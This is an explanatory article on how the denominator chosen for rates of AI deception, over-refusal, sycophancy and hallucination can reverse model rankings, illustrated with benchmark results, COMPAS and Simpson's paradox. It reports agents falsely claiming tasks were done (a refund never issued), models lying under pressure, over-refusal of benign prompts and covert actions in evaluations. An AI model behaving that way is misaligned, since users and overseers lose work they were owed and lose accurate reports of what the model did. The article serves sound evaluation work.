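# How the choice of denominator changes AI model rankings on deception, refusal, sycophancy and fabrication

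## What is a rate of bad behaviour a share of?

AI companies and outside researchers publish test results on how often language models lie, refuse requests, abandon a right answer because the user objected, or make things up. These results are usually percentages, which readers use to rank the models. But evaluators calculate the percentages from different totals, so two evaluators can test the same models, count the same lies and still rank the models in opposite orders.

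A rate's numerator is the number of cases in which the behaviour occurred, and its denominator is the number of cases the evaluator checked for it. Statisticians also call the checked cases the reference class.

People were misreading percentages with unstated denominators long before language models existed. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but the most common choice in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan was that it would rain for 30% of the time. The article also describes a psychiatrist who told patients starting Prozac, an antidepressant, that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant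 that three to five patients in every ten would develop one, but many patients took the percentage as a share of their own sexual encounters and thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of them.

A base rate is how common something is in a whole group, and a conditional probability is how common it is in the part of the group that meets some condition. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, illustrate both with a screening test. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have colorectal cancer, so the base rate is 0.3%. The test comes back positive for 15 of those 30 and for 300 of the 9,970 people without cancer. So half of the people with cancer test positive, but only about 5% of the people who test positive (15 of 315) have cancer. These two conditional probabilities have the same numerator, 15 people, but different denominators.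 Trevena and colleagues advise people who design medical decision aids to always define the denominator and to keep it the same when comparing options.

### The four behaviours

Deception is the hardest of the four to define. Broad definitions cover any output that systematically gives people false beliefs, whatever is happening inside the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the narrower concept of lying, which it defines as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, intending someone to take it as true. The test first puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for a client with something to hide. It then asks about the same fact neutrally, three times, to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. A model that repeats a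 false belief under pressure is inaccurate but, on this definition, honest.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. False success occurs when an agent reports a task as completed but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not do the task or hands it over to a person. Advani defines false success by comparing the agent's claim with the database, regardless of what the agent believed, so the term covers sincere mistakes as well as lies.

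Whether a refusal is bad depends on the request, so evaluators tend to use separate sets of harmful and benign prompts. For its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests separately from the rate of over-refusal, which it defines as "refusing to respond to benign prompts". A single refusal rate across both sets would mean very little, because a rise could come from refusing more harmful requests or more benign ones.

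Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. A common way to test for it is to ask a factual question, push back on the answer and see whether the model changes it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges during training, separates regressive sycophancy, where the model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one, from progressive sycophancy, where it changes an incorrect answer to a correct one. The word "sycophancy" doesn't fit the second well. *FIGS* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier test, SycEval, whose overall rate counts changes in both directions, so a model that corrects its own mistake after a valid challenge gets a higher sycophancy score. Other tests have no right answer and measure how often the model echoes the user's opinions, or how far it goes to protect the user's self-image.

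Fabrication is stating invented content as fact. Much of the literature calls it hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes it as producing "confident, plausible falsehoods". The researchers asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for and got three different wrong answers. The alternative was abstention, a response that gives no answer, such as "I don't know". In agents, the invented content is often a detail the agent never saw. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats any value, quotation, count or observation as fabricated detail if it depends on evidence the model did not receive. One example is a summary of an attachment that failed to open.

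### Five denominators

Here, an item is one test question, task or scenario put to a model. Evaluators divide the number of bad cases by at least five different totals, and someone might reasonably want to know each of the resulting rates.

| Rate | Formula | Everyday question |
|---|---|---|
| Per item | cases of the behaviour ÷ all items in the test | If I give the model something like this, how often will it happen? |
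| Per attempt | cases of the behaviour ÷ items the model tried to answer or solve | When the model does give me an answer, how often is it made up? |
| Per failure | cases of the behaviour ÷ items the model did not get right | When the model can't do it, how often does it do this instead of telling me? |
| Per opportunity | cases of the behaviour ÷ cases in which it could have occurred | When the model had the chance, how often did it take it? |
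| Per success claim | false claims of success ÷ all claims of success | The agent says it's done. How likely is it that it isn't? |

The rate per item is the easiest to compute, because the evaluator fixes the denominator before the test begins. Ren and colleagues' headline figure for lying is a rate of this kind, the share of all examples on which the model lied. They do not count dodging the question under pressure as lying, but they keep those examples in the denominator. They also keep examples on which the model showed no consistent belief and so had nothing to contradict.

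A rate per item describes the items in the test, which may be nothing like what users ask. For one set of results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, OpenAI built the prompts around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A reader who takes such a rate as the chance of a bad response in ordinary use has mistaken what the rate is a share of, as the Prozac patients did.

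To calculate a rate per attempt, the evaluator has to record abstentions separately from errors. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a grader marks each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstains on the other 52%. Its rate of wrong answers per item is 26%. It attempted 48% of the questions, so its rate per attempt is 26 ÷ 48, or 54%. It failed to get 78% of them right, counting abstentions, so its rate per failure is 26 ÷ 78, or 33%. All three rates correctly describe the same answers, and any of them could be reported as the hallucination rate.

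Advani argues for counting false claims of success per failed task, because an agent that completed its task cannot falsely claim to have completed it. In each of the 100 tasks used by Zhu and colleagues, a tool has failed before the model writes its reply: a page has timed out, a file is missing, or the agent lacks permission. Their rate per task is therefore also their rate per failure. In a test where agents complete some of the tasks, the two rates differ, and only the rate per failure is the same kind of measure as theirs.

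The rate per opportunity generalises the idea. For false success, the opportunities are the failures, but for other behaviours someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity. A model can only be talked out of a right answer if it had one, so *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses only the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that the model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the options. It calls these "the set of questions the model demonstrably knows". The rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion stated by the user flips the answer.

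The same researchers decline to report a rate for a second test, TriviaQA. Its wrong answers came from an automatic search, and a language model filtered the results, so the denominator depended on whether the search could find a sensible wrong answer. Dividing by it would have produced a rate that looked precise but measured the wrong thing. This is a good reason to leave out a percentage, and other evaluators could use it more often.

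The rate per success claim is useful to someone who hands work to an agent. They often can't see which tasks failed, only messages reporting that the work is finished, and they want to know how far to trust those messages. This rate and the rate per failure are related in the same way as the two percentages in the cancer example. Both have the same numerator, the number of failures that the agent reported as successes. The denominator is all failures for the rate per failure and all reported successes for the rate per success claim.

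### One set of counts, two rankings

An invented example shows how the choice of denominator affects a comparison. Models A and B each get the same 200 tasks. A completes 160, fails 40, and reports success on 20 of its failures. B completes 100, fails 100, and reports success on 30 of its failures. Both models try every task and report every completed task as a success.

The rate per item is 20 ÷ 200 for A and 30 ÷ 200 for B. The rate per failure is 20 ÷ 40 for A and 30 ÷ 100 for B. The rate per success claim is 20 ÷ 180 for A and 30 ÷ 130 for B, because A made 160 true reports of success and 20 false ones, while B made 100 true and 30 false.

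| Invented counts | Model A | Model B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| False successes per item | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | 30 ÷ 200 = 15% | A |
| False successes per failure | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | B |
| False successes per success claim | 20 ÷ 180 = 11% | 30 ÷ 130 = 23% | A |

The other two rates add nothing here. Both models tried every task, so the rate per attempt equals the rate per item. The opportunities for false success are the failures, so the rate per opportunity equals the rate per failure. A looks worse on one of the remaining three rates and better on two, but that is no reason to prefer A, because the three rates answer different questions. Readers can reach different conclusions about A from correct figures. Someone who reads only that A misreports half of its failures, against under a third for B, will think A is less honest. Someone who reads only that 11% of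 A's success reports are false, against 23% of B's, will trust A's reports more.

### Whether the judge was right

The reversal does not come from miscounting. Label accuracy is a separate but serious question, because the labels usually come from another language model or a simple text-matching program. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and found that their automated pipeline agreed with the hand labels 86.4% of the time. Advani checked 200 failed runs by hand and found 91.5% agreement.

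Changing a definition can affect a rate far more than errors of this size. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the rate of covert actions in one coding environment fell from 57% to 2.1% after Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of deception.

A dispute of that kind is about the numerator. Suppose a stricter judge decides that four of model A's 20 false reports were too vague to count as claims of success, leaving 16. A's rate falls to 8% per item, 40% per failure and 9% per success claim. A still looks worse than B per failure and better on the other two measures. Even with perfect labels, the choice between the models would still depend on the denominator, and bad labels would make the rates unreliable whichever denominator was used.

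Labels also decide what goes into some of the denominators. If a SimpleQA grader labels a heavily hedged wrong guess "not attempted" instead of "incorrect", the counts of errors and attempts both fall by one. This changes only the numerator of the error rate per item, but it changes both the numerator and the denominator of the error rate per attempt. Anyone checking a rate per attempt therefore has to check how the grader treats hedged answers as well as wrong ones.

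## Why can the same counts rank two models in opposite orders?

False successes occur only on failed tasks, so their number depends on how often the model fails and on how often it misreports a failure. Let f be the failure rate, the share of all tasks that the model fails, and let m be the misreporting rate, the share of those failures that it reports as successes. Then:

rate per item = f × m

In the invented example, this gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for model A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% for model B. B misreports a smaller share of its failures but produces more false reports because it fails much more often.

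A has the higher misreporting rate, but it still has the lower rate per item whenever f × m is smaller for A than for B. Rearranged, that condition is:

m of A ÷ m of B < f of B ÷ f of A

In the example, A's misreporting rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67 times B's, and B's failure rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times A's. The order flips because 1.67 is less than 2.5. If B had failed only 60 of its 200 tasks and still misreported 30% of them, its failure rate would be 1.5 times A's. B's rate per item would then be 9%, compared with 10% for A, and A would look worse on both measures.

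Reversals are therefore most likely between models of very different ability, which matters when a developer compares a new model with an old one. If the new model fails half as often, it will produce fewer false successes per item as long as its misreporting rate less than doubles. A chart of false successes per item would show steady improvement while the model became less and less likely to report its failures.

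For other behaviours too, the rate per item is always the share of items on which the behaviour was possible multiplied by the rate per opportunity. For wrong answers to factual questions, it is the share of questions attempted multiplied by the error rate per attempt. A model can therefore lower its errors per item by abstaining more, without getting any better at the questions it answers.

### From failures to claims

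The rate per success claim also depends on f and m. Suppose that the agent reports all its real successes. Its true claims then cover a share 1 − f of all tasks, and its false claims cover f × m. Dividing the false claims by the true ones gives the odds that a claim is false:

odds of a false success claim = f ÷ (1 − f) × m

f ÷ (1 − f) is the odds of failure, or the number of failures for each success. For A, the odds are 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25, and multiplying by 0.5 gives one false claim for every eight true ones. For B, the odds are 1, and multiplying by 0.3 gives three false claims for every ten true ones. These ratios match the 11% given earlier for A and the 23% for B.

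A's success claims are more reliable than B's if A's misreporting rate per failure, divided by B's, is less than B's odds of failure divided by A's. That threshold is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, while the threshold for A to have the lower rate per item is 2.5. The threshold for claims is always the higher one when B fails more often, because B also has fewer true claims to dilute its false ones. The three measures can therefore split differently than they did in the example. If B misreported only 15% of its failures, it would look better than A per failure (15% against 50%) and per item (7.5% against 10%), but its success claims would be slightly less reliable, with 13% of them false against A's 11%.

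### Base-rate neglect

The odds formula is a case of Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is in general with the evidence about a particular case. People often ignore how common it is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) illustrates this with a problem from psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness identifies it as Green. Tests show that the witness gets either colour right 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green?

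The chance that a cab the witness calls Green is actually Green is 41%, though most people first think it's 80%. Out of 1,000 cabs, 150 are Green, and the witness would call 120 of those Green. The other 850 are Blue, and the witness would mistakenly call 170 of those Green. So only 120 of the 290 cabs the witness calls Green are Green.

When researchers put essentially this problem to 147 people in three studies, the median and most common answers were both 80%. In Bar-Hillel's own test, 36% of subjects gave the witness's accuracy as their answer, and only about 10% came close to 41%. Most subjects in the research were university applicants answering as part of their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try hard. Changing the order of the information or the colour of the majority didn't improve the answers.

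Bar-Hillel (1980) attributes the error to perceived relevance. People let the information that seems most specific to the case override the rest, and combine them only when they seem equally relevant. The witness's report seems more specific than the 15% because it is about this cab rather than cabs in general.

Another problem in the 1977 report is closer to a model comparison because its evidence is itself a rate. In it, the suicide rate among people aged 25 to 35 is three times as high for single people as for married people, and 80% of the age group is married. Participants had to estimate how many out of 100 suicides were of single people. The correct answer is 43, but the median answer was 75, which would be right if the two groups were the same size.

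Readers could easily make the same mistake with a published misreporting rate by taking it as the chance that a success message is false. A misreports half of its failures, but it seldom fails, so most of its "done" messages are true. To judge how far to trust a success message, a user also needs to know how often the agent fails. Advani's measured misreporting rate is 35.6%, or 616 false successes in 1,730 failed runs. If an agent with that rate failed one task in five, 8% of its success claims would be false. If it failed half of its tasks, 26% would be.

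### The COMPAS dispute

A dispute about criminal justice software in 2016 led researchers to work out how these rates constrain each other. COMPAS is a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, and some US courts use the scores when deciding on bail and sentences. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. It treated any score of 5 or more as a "higher risk" rating. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

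| COMPAS rating and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica calculated error rates separately for defendants who reoffended and those who did not. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

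Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that the ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The company argued that unbiased scoring will produce the pattern ProPublica found whenever two groups have different distributions of scores.

Northpointe's argument amounts to dividing the same 805 and 349 mistakes by the number of higher-risk ratings each group received. That gives 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so black defendants, who fared much worse on ProPublica's measure, fare slightly better on Northpointe's. The two denominators are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so in its published answer to Northpointe, which gave 45% and 23% as the shares of higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. The correct shares are 37% and 41%.

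Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the two sides' figures with one equation:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

For COMPAS, the prediction is a higher-risk rating and the truth is whether the person reoffended. The symbols then mean:

- p, the prevalence or base rate: the share of all defendants who reoffended.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people with a higher-risk rating who reoffended.
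- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders to whom COMPAS gave a low-risk rating.
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of people who did not reoffend to whom COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating.

The equation follows from arithmetic alone. Its three parts are reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders, wrong higher-risk ratings ÷ right ones, and right higher-risk ratings ÷ reoffenders. Multiplying them cancels everything except wrong higher-risk ratings ÷ non-reoffenders, which is the false positive rate. ProPublica's counts give 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants.

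Most of the gap comes from the first factor. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ but the positive predictive value is the same for both groups, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Chouldechova found that moving the cut-off for a higher-risk rating did not remove the imbalance.

According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were instead wrong equally often about both groups. Northpointe's measure, the share of higher-risk predictions that were correct, stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, widening the gap from four points to ten.

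A better algorithm would not avoid the problem unless it predicted perfectly. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version of the result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same actual frequency of reoffending in each group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. They also proved that all three can approximately hold only if one of those two cases approximately holds.

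None of this settles which measure a court should use. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how often people with a given score reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) agree with Northpointe about what a score should mean, but argue that the unequal burden of errors is a reason to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring. They also warn that the data record arrests, not crimes, so the base rates are distorted if police arrest black people more often for the same offences.

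*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right because they measured different things. This seems correct about the arithmetic, but ProPublica's charge of bias and Northpointe's denial of it can't both follow from arithmetic alone.

### The same equation for agents

Chouldechova's paper is about defendants and doesn't apply its equation to agents, but the equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction. For an agent, the prediction is whether it claims success, and the truth is whether it succeeded. p is the share of tasks it solves, PPV is the share of its success claims that are true, and FNR is the share of its successes that it doesn't report. FPR, the misreporting rate m, is the share of its failures that it reports as successes.

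Suppose that two agents are equally trustworthy per claim: 90% of each one's success claims are true, and neither leaves a success unreported. One solves 80% of its tasks and the other solves 50%. The equation gives a misreporting rate of 4 × 1/9 = 44% for the stronger agent and 1 × 1/9 = 11% for the weaker one. With 900 tasks each, the counts come out whole:

| | Solves 80% | Solves 50% |
|---|---|---|
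| Tasks completed | 720 | 450 |
| Tasks failed | 180 | 450 |
| Failures reported as successes | 80 | 50 |
| False successes per success claim | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% | 50 ÷ 500 = 10% |
| False successes per failure | 80 ÷ 180 = 44% | 50 ÷ 450 = 11% |
| False successes per item | 80 ÷ 900 = 9% | 50 ÷ 900 = 6% |

A user can rely equally on either agent's success messages, but the stronger agent would look four times as bad in a report on misreported failures. If both agents instead misreported 30% of their failures, 7% of the stronger agent's success claims would be false, compared with 23% of the weaker agent's. When the agents have equal rates on one measure, their rates on the other must differ unless they solve the same share of tasks or never misreport.

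The stronger agent could lower its misreporting rate to 11% while keeping its claims 90% true only if it left three-quarters of its completed tasks unreported, which would be unreasonable.

High reliability per claim can also come from ability alone. If an agent solves 90% of its tasks and always says "done", 90% of its claims are true, but its misreporting rate is 100% because it reports every failure as a success. The rate per success claim therefore helps a user decide whether to believe a message, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent tells its user when something has gone wrong.

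The base rate also depends on who is in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept people it could not follow for two years if they had reoffended, but left them out if they had not. This put 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rate did not change, because its denominator contains no reoffenders, and the false negative rate barely changed. But correcting the base rate, with ProPublica's overall error rates held fixed, lowers the positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%.

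Test designers can have the same effect on an agent's figures, without making a mistake, by adding easy tasks. Suppose 200 easy tasks are added to the 200 that model A attempted, and it completes them all and correctly reports that it did. Its false successes fall from 10% to 5% of all items and from 11% to 5% of its success claims, but it still misreports half of its failures.

### Simpson's paradox

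Combining groups of different sizes can also reverse a ranking, even when the formula stays the same. This is Simpson's paradox, in which one model has a higher rate than another within each group but a lower rate overall.

von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, found an example early in the pandemic. They compared the share of confirmed cases that had ended in death in China by 17 February 2020 and in Italy by 9 March. The overall rate was almost twice as high in Italy. Yet Italy's rate was lower in every ten-year age group except the under-tens, where neither country had recorded a death. Their counts, with the younger groups combined, are:

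| Age | Italy, deaths ÷ cases | China, deaths ÷ cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 4 ÷ 3,238 = 0.1% | 194 ÷ 30,763 = 0.6% |
| 60–69 | 37 ÷ 1,471 = 2.5% | 309 ÷ 8,583 = 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 114 ÷ 1,785 = 6.4% | 312 ÷ 3,918 = 8.0% |
| 80 and over | 202 ÷ 1,532 = 13.2% | 208 ÷ 1,408 = 14.8% |
| All ages | 357 ÷ 8,026 = 4.4% | 1,023 ÷ 44,672 = 2.3% |

The explanation is that the people who had caught the disease and been tested differed between the two countries. People aged 70 or over made up 41% of Italy's confirmed cases but only 12% of China's, and older people were far more likely to die. Applying Italy's fatality rate for each age group to China's mix of ages gives an overall rate of about 1.5%.

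Different testing strategies may have changed which infections became confirmed cases, and therefore the denominator, so this doesn't prove that Italy treated its patients better. von Kügelgen and colleagues also found that Italy's advantage reversed in mid-March, around the time the health-care system reportedly collapsed in parts of the country.

Models A and B show a simpler version of the same paradox, with completed and failed tasks in place of age groups. Completed tasks correspond to the under-tens, since both models have a false-success rate of zero on them. On failed tasks, B has the lower rate, 30% against A's 50%. But B failed half of its tasks and A failed only a fifth, so B, like Italy, has the higher rate overall, 15% against 10%.

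The comparison is limited because a country has little control over its patients' ages, whereas a model's failures are part of its own performance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues separate the total effect of changing country, which includes the change in patients' ages, from the direct effect with ages held fixed. For someone replacing model B with model A, the total effect is a drop in false successes from 15% of tasks to 10%. Holding the number of failures fixed compares only how the two models report them, and A is worse at that.

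Simpson's paradox can occur even when two models get the same questions, if they answer different subsets of them. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Model C answers all the easy ones and gets 5 wrong, then answers only 20 of the hard ones and gets 10 wrong. Model D answers everything, and gets 4 easy questions and 45 hard ones wrong. D has the lower error rate per attempt on both easy questions (4% against 5%) and hard ones (45% against 50%). But C has the lower error rate over the whole test, 12.5% (15 of 120 attempts) against 24.5% (49 of 200), because it skipped 80 of the hard questions.

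## Which model makes up the fewest answers to factual questions?

Model C in the last example had the lower error rate per attempt because it skipped most of the hard questions. Real models also differ in how many hard questions they skip, so anyone who tests their factual knowledge has to decide how to count those skips.

Evaluators usually run a closed-book test, in which a model answers from memory, without web search or documents. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. (Long answers can mix many true and false statements, so evaluators count their errors differently.) A grader sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstaining (a). These counts are enough to work out three of the rates defined earlier:

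| Error rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Per item | i ÷ (c + p + i + a) |
| Per attempt | i ÷ (c + p + i) |
| Per failure | i ÷ (p + i + a) |

The numerator counts every wrong answer, whether the model made it up or repeated a mistake from its training data. A grader who sees only the answer can't tell which happened, so none of the three rates measures fabrication alone.

OpenAI's 2025 SimpleQA results show why accuracy alone doesn't measure how often a model gives wrong answers. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right, two points more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it abstained on only 1% and got 75% wrong, compared with 26% for the newer model. Wrong answers were 76% of o4-mini's attempts and 99% of its failures (the questions it didn't get right), compared with 54% and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. All three denominators rank this pair the same way, but they can produce different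 rankings when one model gets many more questions right than the other.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Many of the hallucination rates people now quote come from AA-Omniscience, a harder test from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract-law case by adding the court and the year of the decision. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. Because the questions are unusually hard, a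 model should do better on ordinary ones.

The model is told to give just the answer and to say clearly if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the response. For one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8. The grader should mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain as an abstention. It should also mark a reply as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know but names two possible answers, one of them right.

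Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model got right. The "hallucination rate" is the rate per failure, i ÷ (p + i + a), which is incorrect answers as a share of all partial answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

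In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). Most models now have lower net scores as a result, although the models themselves haven't got worse.

Removing easy questions affects the three error rates differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. The evaluator then removes 40 of the questions the model got right. The model's error rate per item rises from 20% to 33%, its error rate per attempt rises from 25% to 50%, and its net score falls from 40 to 0. Its rate per failure stays at 50%, because that denominator excludes correct answers. The rate per failure would change for a weaker model that had missed some of the removed questions.

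### Three leaders on one page

On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each measure on the page for version 1.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (54), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

Any two of the published figures are enough to work out most of the missing ones. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.1 got 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. It failed on 32% of the questions, so its rate per failure was 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 65% to 73%.

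For Gemini 4 Carbon, the known figures are the net score and a hallucination rate of 11%. If S is the net score and h the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then:

accuracy = (S + h) ÷ (1 + h)

This gives 0.65 ÷ 1.11, or 59% right, and about 5% wrong. Only the hallucination rate is known for Gemini 4 Argon, but its net score was at most 46, the score of the third-placed model. It therefore got at most about 48% of the questions right and between 2% and 4% wrong.

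| Version 1.1, 1 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% | at most 48% |
| Wrong per item | 22% | 5% | 2–4% |
| Wrong per attempt | 24% | 7% | at least 4% |
| Wrong per failure | 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | at most 46 |

(The rates per attempt leave out partial answers, whose number isn't known.)

On these figures, Gemini 4 Argon made up the fewest answers, both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. No other model could have had a lower share of all questions. Every model apart from the two Gemini models had a hallucination rate of at least 14% and a net score of at most 48, so each got at least 6% of the questions wrong. As a share of questions attempted, one of the two Gemini models made up the fewest answers, and it was Argon if Argon got more than about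 34% of all questions right.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Carbon on all three error rates, so the choice of denominator doesn't change their ranking. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but when it couldn't, it guessed far more often than Carbon did.

These calculations work only if both figures come from the same run. Artificial Analysis tests many models at several levels of reasoning effort and lists each level separately. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, ranked second on net score at its "Max" setting and third on accuracy at "Xhigh", so subtracting one of those scores from the other would mix two sets of answers.

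The leaders also change quickly. In Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate (17%). In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score (32.9). Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis announced on 18 November, so the November leaders may already be out of date.

### Claude Opus 4.8 against GLM-5.2

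In the summer of 2026, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out a case in which the denominator did change the ranking. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a hallucination rate of 28%, against 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 got 47% of the questions right and GLM-5.2 only 25%. The commenter calculated that Opus 4.8 gave wrong answers to 19% of all questions and GLM-5.2 to 21%.

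The commenter's inputs match the published results. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 46.6%, a hallucination rate of 35.9% and a net score of 27.4 for Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives 25.1%, 28.1% and 4 for GLM-5.2. Both results predate version 1.1. They imply the following:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Which looks better |
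|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong per item | 19.2% | 21.0% | Opus 4.8 |
| Wrong per attempt | 29% | 46% | Opus 4.8 |
| Wrong per failure | 35.9% | 28.1% | GLM-5.2 |

The net scores can be used to check these figures. Subtracting 19.2 from 46.6 gives 27.4, and subtracting 21.0 from 25.1 gives 4.1, which rounds to the published 4.

The order flips for the same reason as with the invented models A and B. Opus 4.8's hallucination rate was 1.28 times GLM-5.2's, but GLM-5.2 failed 1.40 times as often as Opus 4.8.

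On the original 6,000 questions, Opus 4.8 gave about 1,150 wrong answers and GLM-5.2 about 1,260. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is small but probably not due to chance, since its sampling error is about 0.7 points. The gap is much larger when only attempted questions are counted. Almost half of the answers GLM-5.2 gave were wrong, compared with less than a third of those from Opus 4.8.

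The rate per item and the rate per attempt can also disagree. In the original results from Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. The larger Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8. Haiku therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong and Opus about 31%. Haiku looks better per item and also per failure, at 26% against 49%. But Haiku answered fewer questions, and 58% of its answers were wrong, against 46% for Opus. A user who believed every answer would have done better with Opus, even though Haiku gave fewer wrong answers in total.

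### Should failures be the denominator?

The argument for dividing by failures is that it isolates what a model does when it can't answer correctly. An error rate per item also depends on how many questions the model can answer. A model that can answer most questions correctly could make up answers to all the rest and still have a low error rate per item. Fable 5.1 is a mild example. It got 22% of the questions wrong, about the same share as GLM-5.2 did on the older, easier version, but it gave a wrong answer to more than two-thirds of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

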